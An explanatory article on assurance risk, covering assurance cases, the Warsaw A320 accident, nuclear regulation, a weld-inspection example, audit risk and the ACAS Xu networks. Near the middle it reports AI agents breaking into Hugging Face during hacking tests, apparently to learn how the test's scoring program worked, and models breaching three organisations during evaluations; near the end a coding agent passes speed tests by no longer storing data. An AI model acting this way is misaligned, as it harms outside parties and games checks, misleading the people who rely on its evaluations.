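# Assurance risk in AI systems: why AI is harder to assure than conventional software

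## How conventional software is assured

In engineering, assurance is the work of using evidence and argument to give people justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and medical device manufacturers do this work before anyone depends on their software, and regulators examine the result. The work can go wrong, so that a system passes every check and is still unfit for use. Assurance risk is the risk that comes from such failures in the checking. It is larger for artificial intelligence (AI) than for conventional software because of what the established methods assume.

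### Claims, evidence and arguments

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint standard from ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be ...". A claim is a true-or-false statement that specifies a property of the system, limits on the property's value, the conditions and period for which those limits hold, and how much uncertainty is tolerable. "The pump delivers within 5 per cent of the set dose, at room temperature, for five years" is close to a claim, lacking only the tolerable uncertainty, whereas "the pump is safe" gives no limits, conditions or period. An assurance case is a document that sets out the claim, the evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Evidence is the data that the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits.

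ISO/IEC/IEEE require an assurance case's argument to be sound, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. On a strict reading, a case with one false premise is not an assurance case. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* require only arguments and evidence "intended to demonstrate assurance". This looser wording fits practice better, because the people who approve a case have no independent way to confirm that its premises are true.

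Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements fit the real need. Usage varies, which can mislead readers. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses "validation" for tests of the finished system against its functional, performance and interface requirements, which would be verification in the York vocabulary.

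### One requirement on its way through the V

Engineers often draw the development of critical software as a V. They work down the left arm, turning a need into requirements, the requirements into a design, and the design into code. They then work up the right arm, testing single pieces of code, then the pieces together, then the whole system, each level against the matching level on the left. Reviewers read the work at every step. Traceability connects the stages by letting engineers follow each requirement to the code and to the tests that check it, and back again.

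The Airbus A320 is a well-documented example. *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, a set of lecture slides by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, presents a simplified version. The top-level requirement, which nobody disputes, was that the aircraft must not use its ground braking systems unless it is on the ground, because using spoilers (panels that reduce the wing's lift) or reverse thrust in the air could be catastrophic.

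Design came next, and no sensor measures "on the ground" directly. The designers therefore replaced the phrase with conditions that sensors can measure. An air/ground signal became true when a weight of more than 12 tonnes rested on both main landing gears. A wheel-speed signal became true when the wheels on either gear turned faster than 72 knots. A radio altimeter supplied a third signal, true below 10 feet. Reverse thrust required the air/ground signal. Spoilers and wheel brakes required

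wheel speed OR (altitude below 10 feet AND air/ground signal).

Programmers then coded this logic across several onboard computers. On the right arm of the V, a tester would feed in loads and wheel speeds on either side of the thresholds and compare each output with the rule. Reviewers would check whether the rule still had the same meaning as the original requirement.

Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right against a crosswind that had become a tailwind, so only one landing gear took weight. Its wheels slid over the standing water instead of spinning up. The two signals used to detect a landing, weight on the landing gear and wheel spin, therefore stayed false, and the pilots had no manual override. According to Kelly's approximate reconstruction, the aircraft ran for 12 seconds and almost a kilometre before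 braking began. It hit an earth bank near the end of the runway, and two people died. Every major computer involved had worked to its specification, so the failure was in validation, at the step from requirement to design, rather than in verification.

### Why software failures are systematic

No part of the A320's software broke that day. Kelly compares software with a warning lamp, which can blow. Engineers who have tested enough lamps can predict what fraction will blow in a year. Software does not wear out. It fails only where somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or coding it, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. ISO/IEC/IEEE call this a systematic failure. A spare copy of the same program offers no protection against such a mistake, because both copies contain it. Confidence therefore has to come from preventing mistakes during development, and from finding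 and removing the ones that get in anyway.

It still makes sense to give software a probability of failure because, although a mistake in it is always present, the situations that trigger the mistake occur by chance, as wet runways and shifting winds do. Nuclear engineers therefore speak of the probability of failure on demand, a demand being an occasion when the system must act correctly. Without a robust justification, ONR generally accepts no claim better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system. It considers 1 failure in 10,000 demands the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. It also expects the case for the software to rest mainly on deterministic methods such as analysis, with statistical testing in support.

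The amount of assurance work required depends on the harm the software could cause if it were wrong. Standards grade this work by integrity level, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as a degree of confidence that a system meets a claim about reducing risk. This confidence is closely related to the likelihood that the claim is true, but they are not the same. Industrial standards use safety integrity levels, and aviation standards use development assurance levels. In aviation, according to Kelly, Level C requires tests that execute every statement of the code. Level B adds tests that take every decision both ways. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

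The braking rule has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, of which a Level A test set needs only four. One of the four must have the wheels not spinning, the altitude below 10 feet and the air/ground signal false, because otherwise a tester cannot show that the air/ground signal makes any difference. The aircraft at Warsaw was in exactly this state. A tester would have run this test, seen no braking, found that the rule called for no braking, and recorded a pass. More rigorous testing of this kind makes the code more likely to match the rule, but it does not correct a bad rule.

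Despite their place in the standards, higher levels may not make software safer. Kelly notes that no significant body of evidence links either scheme of levels to the risk reduction achieved. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly describe the idea that higher levels mean fewer critical failures as an assumption that an earlier conference paper had questioned.

### The "4+1" principles

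Aviation, railways, cars and general industry each have their own software standards, with different terms and recommended techniques. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly argue in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* that these standards share a small core, and they illustrate nearly every part of it with an accident or a near miss.

1. Developers must define safety requirements that address the specific ways in which the software can contribute to a hazard. Some infusion pumps registered one keystroke as several, so that a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. "The software shall be correct" is no defence against that, whereas a requirement about repeated keystrokes is.
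2. The intent of those requirements must survive as engineers break them down into detail. Warsaw is the example.
3. The software must satisfy the requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because software shut down its descent engines too early, and the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.
4. Developers must also identify and deal with hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005, a backup accelerometer failed and the software went back to using one that had failed four years earlier, because a restart had wiped the record of the first failure. The crew had to disengage the autopilot and fly back by hand.

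The "+1" is not counted as a fifth principle because it applies to all of the other four. The confidence established in each of them should match how much the software contributes to the risk. The Boeing 777's flight computer is the only means of controlling the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw, so its developers had to work to the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B protects its reactor with a computerised system and an independent hard-wired one. Hawkins and colleagues point out that less confidence is needed in the computerised system than if it were used alone, because the hard-wired system can catch its failures.

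Principles two and four are easy to confuse. The second concerns whether the detailed design still does what people wanted, while the fourth concerns anything else the design does. Kelly observes that standards cover the first three principles well and the fourth less well.

### The two legs of UK nuclear practice

Mistakes enter software during development, so a regulator who looks only at the finished program sees too little. Eleven nuclear regulators and technical bodies from nine countries start from this premise in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). They call for evidence about the product, about the process people actually followed, and about the competence of the staff.

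UK nuclear practice divides the evidence into two legs. The first, production excellence, requires developers to show that they did everything well, from the first specification to the commissioned system. They must show good design practice under current standards, a working quality management system, and a test programme that checks every function. People who took no part in specification or design must carry out the verification.

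The second leg consists of independent confidence building measures. A team independent of the suppliers re-examines the final software, preferably by different methods. The team analyses the product, checks the design and production processes, and assesses the test programme. The two legs are meant to differ enough that one will catch a mistake the other misses.

The assessment of the production process and the independent checks also inform each other. If the developers find weaknesses in their own process, ONR expects them to add compensating measures and justify their choice. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, this counts against the production process even after the developers fix them all, because the process has probably missed others.

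### What the methods take for granted

In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, the British safety consultancy Adelard sets out three premises on which conventional assurance rests. Any approval of a finished product also relies on a fourth, implicit premise.

The specification gives the expected behaviour for every input or sequence of inputs, so a tester can always tell a pass from a failure. A reviewer can read the design and understand how a design choice affects behaviour. With enough analysis and testing, engineers can find faults and then remove them or otherwise deal with them. The product stays the same, so evidence about the version in the laboratory also applies to the version in service.

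None of the four assumptions holds perfectly even for conventional software. The A320's detailed rules did not cover a banked landing on a flooded runway. The fault in the Boeing 777 went undetected through years of service. During the first Gulf War, a rounding error in the software of a Patriot missile battery grew until the battery failed to track an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Kelly says that nobody can prove a set of safety requirements complete, even with unlimited money. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) also finds a large gap between showing that developers followed a good process and showing that the software is good. Conventional assurance is therefore a weaker guarantee than a certificate may suggest. But its assumptions are close enough to the truth for the methods to be useful, and after an accident engineers can usually say which assumption failed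 and where.

In Adelard's judgement, the gap is much wider for AI, and each of the four fails for its own reasons. The regulators have not relaxed their demands because of this; the task force states that its common positions still apply to AI.

### How a machine-learning component gets its behaviour

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which developers supply data instead of writing rules. In supervised learning, they collect examples and label each one with the right answer. They also choose a model, often a neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs an example through the calculation, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then test the trained model on examples kept out of training.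 They often also set aside "validation data" to track progress during training, which is another sense of the word "validation". Other forms of machine learning use unlabelled data or a reward for reaching a goal.

The code that carries out the calculation is ordinary software, usually quite short, and reveals little about what the component does. *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* points out that developers could train the same generic neural-network program to perform two very different functions. The component's behaviour is determined by numbers learned from the training data.

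Developers can fix a model's parameters before the system enters service or let the system keep learning in use. Adelard considers the second option infeasible to assure in most cases, because someone would have to show in advance that every possible change is safe.

### An invented example: finding cracks in welds

In this invented example, a manufacturer makes steel pipe and X-rays every weld. An AI component, trained on X-ray images that experienced inspectors have labelled "cracked" or "sound", gives each new image a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, a human inspector examines the weld. Otherwise, the pipe ships without further inspection. The developers fixed the component's parameters before it entered service. Conventional software around the component loads the images, compares the scores with the threshold and keeps the records. Its developers can take this software through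 the V-model in the usual way.

In this example, a demand is one image of a cracked weld. Images of sound welds are not demands, because an error on one wastes inspection time but does not leave a cracked pipe in service. Lowering the threshold catches more cracks but also sends more sound welds to the inspector.

The manufacturer sets a target of at most 1 miss in 1,000 demands. If the plant makes 200,000 welds a year and 1 in 200 has a crack, the component faces 1,000 demands a year, and the target allows an average of one cracked weld a year to ship. In the form that ISO/IEC/IEEE prescribe, the claim would be roughly that the component misses no more than 1 crack in 1,000 in welds of the stated grades and thicknesses of steel, X-rayed with the stated equipment, for as long as nobody changes the component. The grades, thicknesses and equipment are the component's operating conditions, the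 range of inputs and circumstances for which the manufacturer claims that it works.

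## What assurance risk is, and how it differs from the risk of wrong outputs

Suppose the developers of the weld component test it on several thousand X-ray images of cracked welds, and it misses none. The manufacturer takes this as good evidence for its claim of at most 1 miss in 1,000 demands. Before the test, however, someone had removed the blurred images while tidying the collection. In the plant, 1 cracked weld in 20 produces a blurred image, and the component misses all of them, so the plant ships about 50 cracked pipes a year instead of 1.

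Those 50 pipes and the harm they cause are output risk, which combines how often the system is wrong in use with the consequences of its errors. The discarded images are a matter of assurance risk because they led the manufacturer to believe a false claim, and so to rely on a component it would otherwise have repaired or refused. They did not make the component worse, since it would have missed the same cracks if nobody had tested it.

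### A working definition

"Assurance risk" has no settled definition in engineering. The closest official terms come from accountancy, where "assurance" means professional work that raises other people's confidence in a statement, such as a company's environmental report. The *Glossary* (2009) of an auditing handbook defines "assurance engagement risk" as the risk that the practitioner "expresses an inappropriate conclusion" when the information being examined is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for such work, keeps the wording but shortens the term to "engagement risk". The standard excludes the practitioner's own business losses, such as those from lawsuits and bad publicity, from this term.

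Engineering needs a wider definition of assurance risk than accounting does. The accountants' definition starts from information that is wrong, so it covers only false acceptance, which means approving something that is not good enough. In engineering, assurance risk is the risk that arises from the assurance process itself, especially the risk that the process supports a wrong conclusion about a system. This definition covers false rejection as well, which means rejecting a system that is good enough, and any harm the assessment causes while it is under way.

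### Known gaps and accepted risks

Two neighbouring terms are easy to mistake for assurance risk. An assurance deficit is a specific gap in knowledge that weakens an assurance case. In the weld example, nobody knows how the component scores blurred images. According to the University of York's *Managing assurance deficits*, such gaps always exist, because nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its environment. The guidance lists four ways of dealing with a known gap, and the manufacturer could use any of them:

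- change the design, for instance by adding a program that detects blur and sends those images to the inspector;
- restrict the use, by running the component only on production lines whose X-ray machines rarely blur;
- fill the gap, by collecting blurred images of cracked welds and testing the component on them;
- accept the risk that comes with the gap.

The manufacturer can relax a restriction as it learns more from operation, without having exposed anyone to an intolerable risk in the meantime.

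All four options depend on somebody noticing the gap. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a method for finding gaps in an assurance case by examining three kinds of assertion. Assertions about context include the assumption that the plant's images are sharp. Assertions about evidence include the accuracy of the labels on the test images. Inferences include the step from "no misses in the test" to "at most 1 miss in 1,000 in the plant". For each assertion, the people making the case should give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts, and explain why those doubts are too small to cause concern. Examining the assertions about context or the inferences in this way would probably have brought up the discarded images.

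Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the protective measures are in place. Assurance risk is partly the risk that the stated residual risk is wrong. The one cracked pipe a year that the target allows is a residual risk that the manufacturer has accepted. The manufacturer can insure against that pipe or warn its customers, but it cannot do either for the other 49 because it does not know about them.

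### A hundred candidate systems

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of a regulator's process matters when the systems stay the same. Suppose the regulator receives 100 systems, 80 good and 20 bad. A good system is one that meets its target. Somebody has to set that target beforehand, so *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes "How good does it have to be?" among its four key questions. The regulator's process accepts 90 per cent of the good systems. The table shows the results if it accepts 10 per cent or 40 per cent of the bad ones.

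| | Accepts 10% of bad systems | Accepts 40% of bad systems |
|---|---|---|
| Good systems accepted | 72 | 72 |
| Bad systems accepted | 2 | 8 |
| All systems accepted | 74 | 80 |
| Bad systems as a share of those accepted | 2.7% | 10% |
| Good systems rejected | 8 | 8 |

The code is the same in both columns, but a buyer who picks an approved system at random is almost four times as likely to get a bad one if the weaker process approved it.

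The reliability of approvals also depends on how many of the candidates are good. If only 40 of the 100 were good, the better process would accept 36 good systems and 6 bad ones, so 14 per cent of the approved systems would be bad. A process with a good record on conventional software could therefore give much less reliable approvals for AI, even with the same error rates, simply because fewer of the candidates are good.

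In practice, a regulator does not know any of these percentages. It sees 74 approvals and cannot tell which 2 are mistakes until something goes wrong. The 8 good systems it rejected are even harder to count, because they never enter service and so nobody sees them work. Auditors face the same two errors when they check a sample of a company's records. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, calls them the risk of incorrect acceptance and the risk of incorrect rejection.

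### What a wrong rejection costs

A wrong rejection can do physical harm as well as waste money. Suppose each of the 100 candidates is a weld component for a separate plant. Without a component, inspectors hurry through all 200,000 images, and the plant ships 20 cracked pipes a year. With a good component it ships 1, and with a bad one 50. The regulator therefore adds 30 cracked pipes a year for each bad component it accepts, and fails to prevent 19 for each good one it rejects.

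On these invented figures, the better of the two processes causes 60 extra cracked pipes a year through its 2 false acceptances, and 152 through its 8 false rejections. If the regulator responded by becoming so strict that it accepted no bad components and only 80 per cent of the good ones, false acceptances would fall to zero, but the 16 false rejections would cause 304 extra cracked pipes a year, compared with 212 from both kinds of error before. The result would be quite different for a system that offered only convenience and replaced nothing that protects people, because rejecting it would do little harm.

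Adelard accepts this reasoning for nuclear sites. It thinks an AI component cannot feasibly be made as reliable as conventional software at present. Even so, it allows that a component might reduce existing risks by more than it adds, and that using it would then be justified, as long as the risks are tolerable and the operator has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) mentions the possibility of grading AI components in a way that also counts the safety risk of not using them. It adds that in some safety-critical applications the risks may rule AI out.

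Regulators have a reason to lean towards rejection regardless of the numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the British government, attributes part of the cost and delay in the nuclear sector to risk aversion, which arises because the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success". The taskforce was asked to propose radical reforms, and the statement is a judgement from experience rather than a measurement. But it is consistent with the fact that harm from a wrong approval is easier to see than harm from a wrong rejection. If an approved pipe cracks and injures someone, the injury can be traced to the person who signed the approval, whereas nobody investigates an accident that a rejected system would have prevented.

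### Harm done by the assessment itself

Testing the weld component can hardly hurt anyone, because the testers run it on stored images, but a system that can act on the world can do harm during a test. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while the developer OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI describes the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the agents' behaviour and concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. In the same month, another developer, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured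 evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These break-ins do not fit well under output risk, even though the models did something they should not have done. An estimate of output risk describes a system in its intended use, and approval decisions exist to control that risk. Here, withholding approval would have come too late. The harm reached outsiders because testers had set hacking tasks and relied on an enclosure that failed to contain the models.

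Testers could avoid most of this harm by making their tests less realistic, giving the system weaker tools and no access to the outside world. But they would then learn less about how it behaves with stronger tools and outside access, which would increase another form of assurance risk, the risk of false acceptance.

### The auditors' formula

Financial auditors often break down the risk of a wrong conclusion in this way:

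audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that an error large enough to matter gets into the accounts. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, combines the first two into the "risks of material misstatement". It calls audit risk a function of these and detection risk, but does not specify that they are multiplied.

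The formula also applies to the weld component. Suppose half of all newly trained components fail to meet the target, the developers' own tests miss 40 per cent of those failures (the developers repair the rest), and an independent assessor misses 10 per cent of the failures that remain. The probability that a component is bad and still accepted is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. This matches the better process in the table, where 20 of the 100 candidates were bad and the regulator accepted 2 of them.

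The formula is useful for planning work. If the developers' tests are weak, the assessor has to be more thorough to reach the same final figure. But engineers who borrow the formula for AI run into several difficulties.

One limitation is that the formula gives the proportion of all candidates that are bad but approved, whereas a buyer wants to know the proportion of approved systems that are bad. In the example, the two figures are close, at 2 per cent and 2.7 per cent. But if an assessor approved the same 2 bad components and only 10 good ones, the formula would still give 2 per cent, while 2 of the 12 approved components, or 17 per cent, would be bad. The formula leaves out false rejections, which raise the proportion of approved components that are bad.

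Each factor in the multiplication must also be the chance of a miss given that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If the assessor tests the component on the developers' tidied collection, the assessor will miss the problem with blurred images almost every time the developers do. For components with that fault, detection risk is then close to 100 per cent instead of 10 per cent. UK nuclear practice requires independent checks, preferably by different methods, for much the same reason.

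Auditors can usually lower detection risk by examining more records. The PCAOB separates the risk that comes from looking only at a sample from "nonsampling risk", which remains even if the auditor examines every document and includes the failure to recognise an error in one of them. The PCAOB nevertheless holds that good planning, supervision and conduct can make nonsampling risk negligible. This is reasonable when an auditor can compare an invoice with a ledger and with written accounting rules, but much less so when someone assesses an AI component on a task where experts disagree about the right answer. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard requires suitable criteria for assurance work, because without them any conclusion is open to individual interpretation.

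Financial accounts describe what has already happened, whereas a claim about an AI component is mostly about images that nobody has taken yet. Accounts are also either materially misstated or not, but bad components differ enormously. One may miss 2 cracks in 1,000 and another 200. The formula counts both as a single failure, so judging how serious a false acceptance would be also requires some measure of harm.

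*ISAE 3000*, a standard for accountants, lists the formula's three components without multiplying them, and describes weighing them as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Engineers could copy one of its practices, which is to show the strength of a conclusion in its wording. After "reasonable assurance" work, the practitioner gives an opinion on whether the statement is right. After "limited assurance" work, which involves fewer procedures and a higher engagement risk, the practitioner reports only whether they have found anything that suggests the statement is wrong.

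### How an assurance process goes wrong

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger had existed in the aircraft's design for decades.

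Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had drawn up a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to find the flaw. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave the customer the impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, did not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption shared by nearly everyone involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, an assumption that leads people to treat a safety case as paperwork.

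Once the safety case existed, anybody who worried about the aircraft could point to a completed analysis and no longer had a reason to look again. This is false acceptance, and the difficulties of software or AI did not cause it. The safety case did not start the fire either, since the duct would have been just as hot without it. The manufacturer, the customer and the independent adviser all made the same mistake because they shared the same belief.

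Assurance work is prone to this kind of bias because someone first writes down the claim that a system is safe and then looks for evidence to support it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by practitioners from Britain's network for safety-critical systems, warns that a tendency to seek support for a claim can reduce confidence in the case's conclusions. The group is particularly concerned about claims entered in the case before there is any evidence, because these can become "self-fulfilling prophecies". It recommends critical review and a deliberate search for evidence against the claim. At the weld plant, an engineer told to find cracks that the component misses would probably have tried blurred images right away.

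Using AI in the review itself is a newer source of bias. An AI tool can summarise a long safety submission, check it against a standard and flag anomalies. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) examines how this affects reviewers. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. Reviewers may overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it, or accept a finding that other evidence contradicts. High accuracy does not remove this danger. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort.

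The best measurements come from medicine. In a randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without AI assistance. Compared with no assistance, an accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased model's reasoning made little difference, as accuracy was still 9.1 points lower. Across several other studies that Stein cites, clinicians who started with the correct answer switched to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

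These figures may not carry over to regulators, who spend months rather than minutes on a review, work in several layers and must justify their decisions in writing. Stein acknowledges these advantages, and that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation because such tools are still rare there. But he doubts that layers of review are enough on their own. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, and each reviewer in a long chain may assume that someone else has checked the tool. Assurance risk can therefore grow even when the product under review contains no AI.

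### Is it only uncertainty about output risk?

A sceptic might argue that assurance risk is just uncertainty about the risk of wrong outputs. The manufacturer cares about cracked pipes, and poor assurance just means that it knows less about how many the component will miss. On this view, a single probability distribution over the miss rate, wide if the evidence is weak and narrow if it is strong, would contain everything that matters, and treating assurance risk as a separate risk would only lead people to count the same doubt twice.

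Burton and Herd lend this view some support. They define "assurance uncertainty" as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. They interpret it as uncertainty in observing how much uncertainty remains in the system, which makes it secondary to the system's own uncertainty. The sceptic is also right that, for a single decision about a single system, an assessor can fold the probability that a claim is false into one overall expected failure rate, and should not then count the same doubt again.

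However, the distribution can only include doubts that the assessor has. Burton and Herd use a scale of doubt from the economist Sheila Dow. It runs from plain randomness, through degrees of belief such as a confidence interval expresses, to doubts about whether the evidence is complete, and then to doubts about whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. The manufacturer's test addresses the lower part of the scale. If it ran another 100,000 sharp images through the component without a miss, its estimate would become far more precise but would still be wrong by a factor of 50 or more. The flaw is in the selection of images, which belongs higher on the scale, and no number of results from the same collection will reveal it.

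Burton and Herd connect this with the distinction that another economist, Frank Knight, drew in 1921 between "risk", where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "uncertainty", where they do not. Where certainty is out of reach, safety assurance tries to ensure that decisions are made under risk rather than uncertainty. The manufacturer believed it was accepting known odds of 1 in 1,000, but it did not know the odds and could not have discovered this from its own distribution.

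Two of the three forms of assurance risk do not fit the sceptic's account. A component that a regulator wrongly rejects has no outputs in service to be uncertain about, and the loss comes from the 19 cracked pipes a year that it would have stopped. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, and they would have been just as damaging if the testers had known the models' exact failure rates in normal use.

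A process also handles more than one system. If a test laboratory routinely discards blurred images, every component it passes may have the same weakness, and all the plants that rely on its approvals will ship cracked pipes at once. Someone who assesses the components one at a time, each with its own distribution, may treat their errors as independent and expect them to average out, because the shared cause is visible only to someone who examines the laboratory.

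Assurance risk is hard to measure. Researchers have proposed several mathematical schemes for scoring the confidence that an assurance case deserves, but Burton and Herd observe that these schemes need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, and those values are themselves uncertain and subjective. Figures like the 10 and 40 per cent in the table are very hard to find out in practice. Still, one process can be better than another even if nobody knows their exact error rates, and sometimes there is direct evidence that a process is weak, as when an independent team finds serious faults that the developers' tests missed.

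The distinction matters most when the manufacturer decides what to do next. Retraining the component on blurred images may lower its output risk, but if the only available test still contains only sharp images, nobody will know whether the retraining worked. If a second team tests the component on its own images from the plant, including blurred ones, it lowers the assurance risk without changing the component. The component still misses 50 cracks in 1,000, but the manufacturer now knows this and can keep it out of the plant.

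## Imprecise requirements

To count the cracks that the weld component misses, a tester has to know which images show a crack. A tester of conventional software can look up the right answer in the specification, but the weld component's developers had only images that inspectors had labelled and a one-line instruction to flag every image that shows a crack.

### Why the specification is missing

Adelard regards this as the usual situation for AI components. Its argument can be set out in steps:

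1. Conventional assurance presupposes a specification of correct behaviour for every input.
2. People use AI for tasks that would otherwise need human judgement, such as recognising objects. Some inputs have no single correct answer, and in complex optimisation problems nobody may know exactly what the best answer is.
3. If someone had a deterministic way to find the correct answer for every input, they could probably build the function without AI.
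4. It is therefore often impossible to specify an AI component completely, and equally impossible to list every way in which it can fail.
5. Developers instead write a general requirement, such as finding the people in an image, and collect examples that fit it. The examples drive the component's behaviour, so the training data becomes the specification.

Training data is a specification only in a loose sense. A written rule covers cases that its author never saw, but a collection of images covers only its own examples, and the training process determines how the component handles other cases. Data can also contain patterns that nobody intended. Adelard gives the example of a component trained to find anomalies in medical X-rays that learns to recognise the name of the hospital where most of the positive cases came from. This component performs well on its training data. Adelard expects such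 mismatches between what the designers meant and what their data represents, and considers them a serious obstacle to showing that anyone understands the component's behaviour.

### A function known for every input

Collision avoidance for drones is a useful test of the argument because engineers applied AI to a function they already knew completely. The ACAS Xu system advises a drone to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or to do nothing. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the system rounds the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft to the nearest point on a grid, then looks up the advice in a table. There are five tables, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each covers nearly 90 million situations.

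The tables are a complete specification over that grid, and they also work as a program. But they take up gigabytes, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed replacing them with neural networks because the tables were too large for current aircraft electronics. According to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), one such project compressed two gigabytes of tables into 45 networks that needed 2.4 megabytes.

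Adelard's third step still holds in this example, since the table is the version without AI. However, the example shows that an AI component may have a complete specification, because engineers sometimes choose AI to save memory. They may not have needed AI here, as Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables' advice exactly by merging identical parts of the decision logic.

With a complete specification, engineers can count a component's errors. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, situation by situation. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations that required no action, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that required a turn. An average over all situations would have hidden this difference. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, and the 2018 paper reported simulations in which its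 networks did as well as the original table. Engineers can also use the table to contain the errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid design in which a verification tool checks the network against the table region by region, so that the system can fall back on the table wherever the network is unreliable. The manufacturer of the weld component can do neither, because nobody has a table of all possible X-ray images with the right answer for each.

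A collision avoidance system exists to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter, not to agree with a table. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these networks checks properties of the networks by themselves. They analysed whole encounters and found the early prototype unsafe, even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight.

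### The semantic gap

In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. The gap arises when the intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the explicit specification. They name three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the same qualities in the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to a system that lacks their understanding of the context.

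When an AI component replaces a person, the decisions it takes over are easy to overlook. An experienced inspector who is told only to look for cracks will also report an image that is too dark to read or shows the wrong weld. Nobody wrote this requirement down because inspectors didn't need to be told. The component gives the dark image a low score for cracks, so the pipe is shipped.

The gap is wider for some tasks than for others. Burton and McDermid expect less uncertainty from a function that reads traffic signs and warns of the speed limit than from one that recognises pedestrians in a city. Sign designs are standardised, which makes them easier to specify than the appearance of pedestrians. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) describe "pedestrian" as an inherently unspecifiable concept in their research survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous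 Systems*. A developer can list people in wheelchairs, people in costume and people carrying ladders, but the list will still be incomplete.

### Three relations that have to hold

When a system passes its tests and then disappoints, it helps to know where the mistake lies. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, provide a way to locate it. They write about programs produced by AI coding agents, but their scheme applies to software in general. An accepted program will do what people want if three relations hold:

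- the requirements capture what people intend;
- the model of the world, meaning the assumptions about inputs and conditions, fits the real world;
- the program meets the requirements under those assumptions.

An acceptance test checks only whether the program meets the requirements. In one example, an agent told to speed up a data storage program made it about six times faster by no longer storing the data. The values in the speed test were predictable, so the new program recalculated them on request and passed every correctness test. The requirements did not capture the intent, because nobody had written down that a data store must keep whatever its users put in. Real users also supply arbitrary values, so the test's model of real use was wrong.

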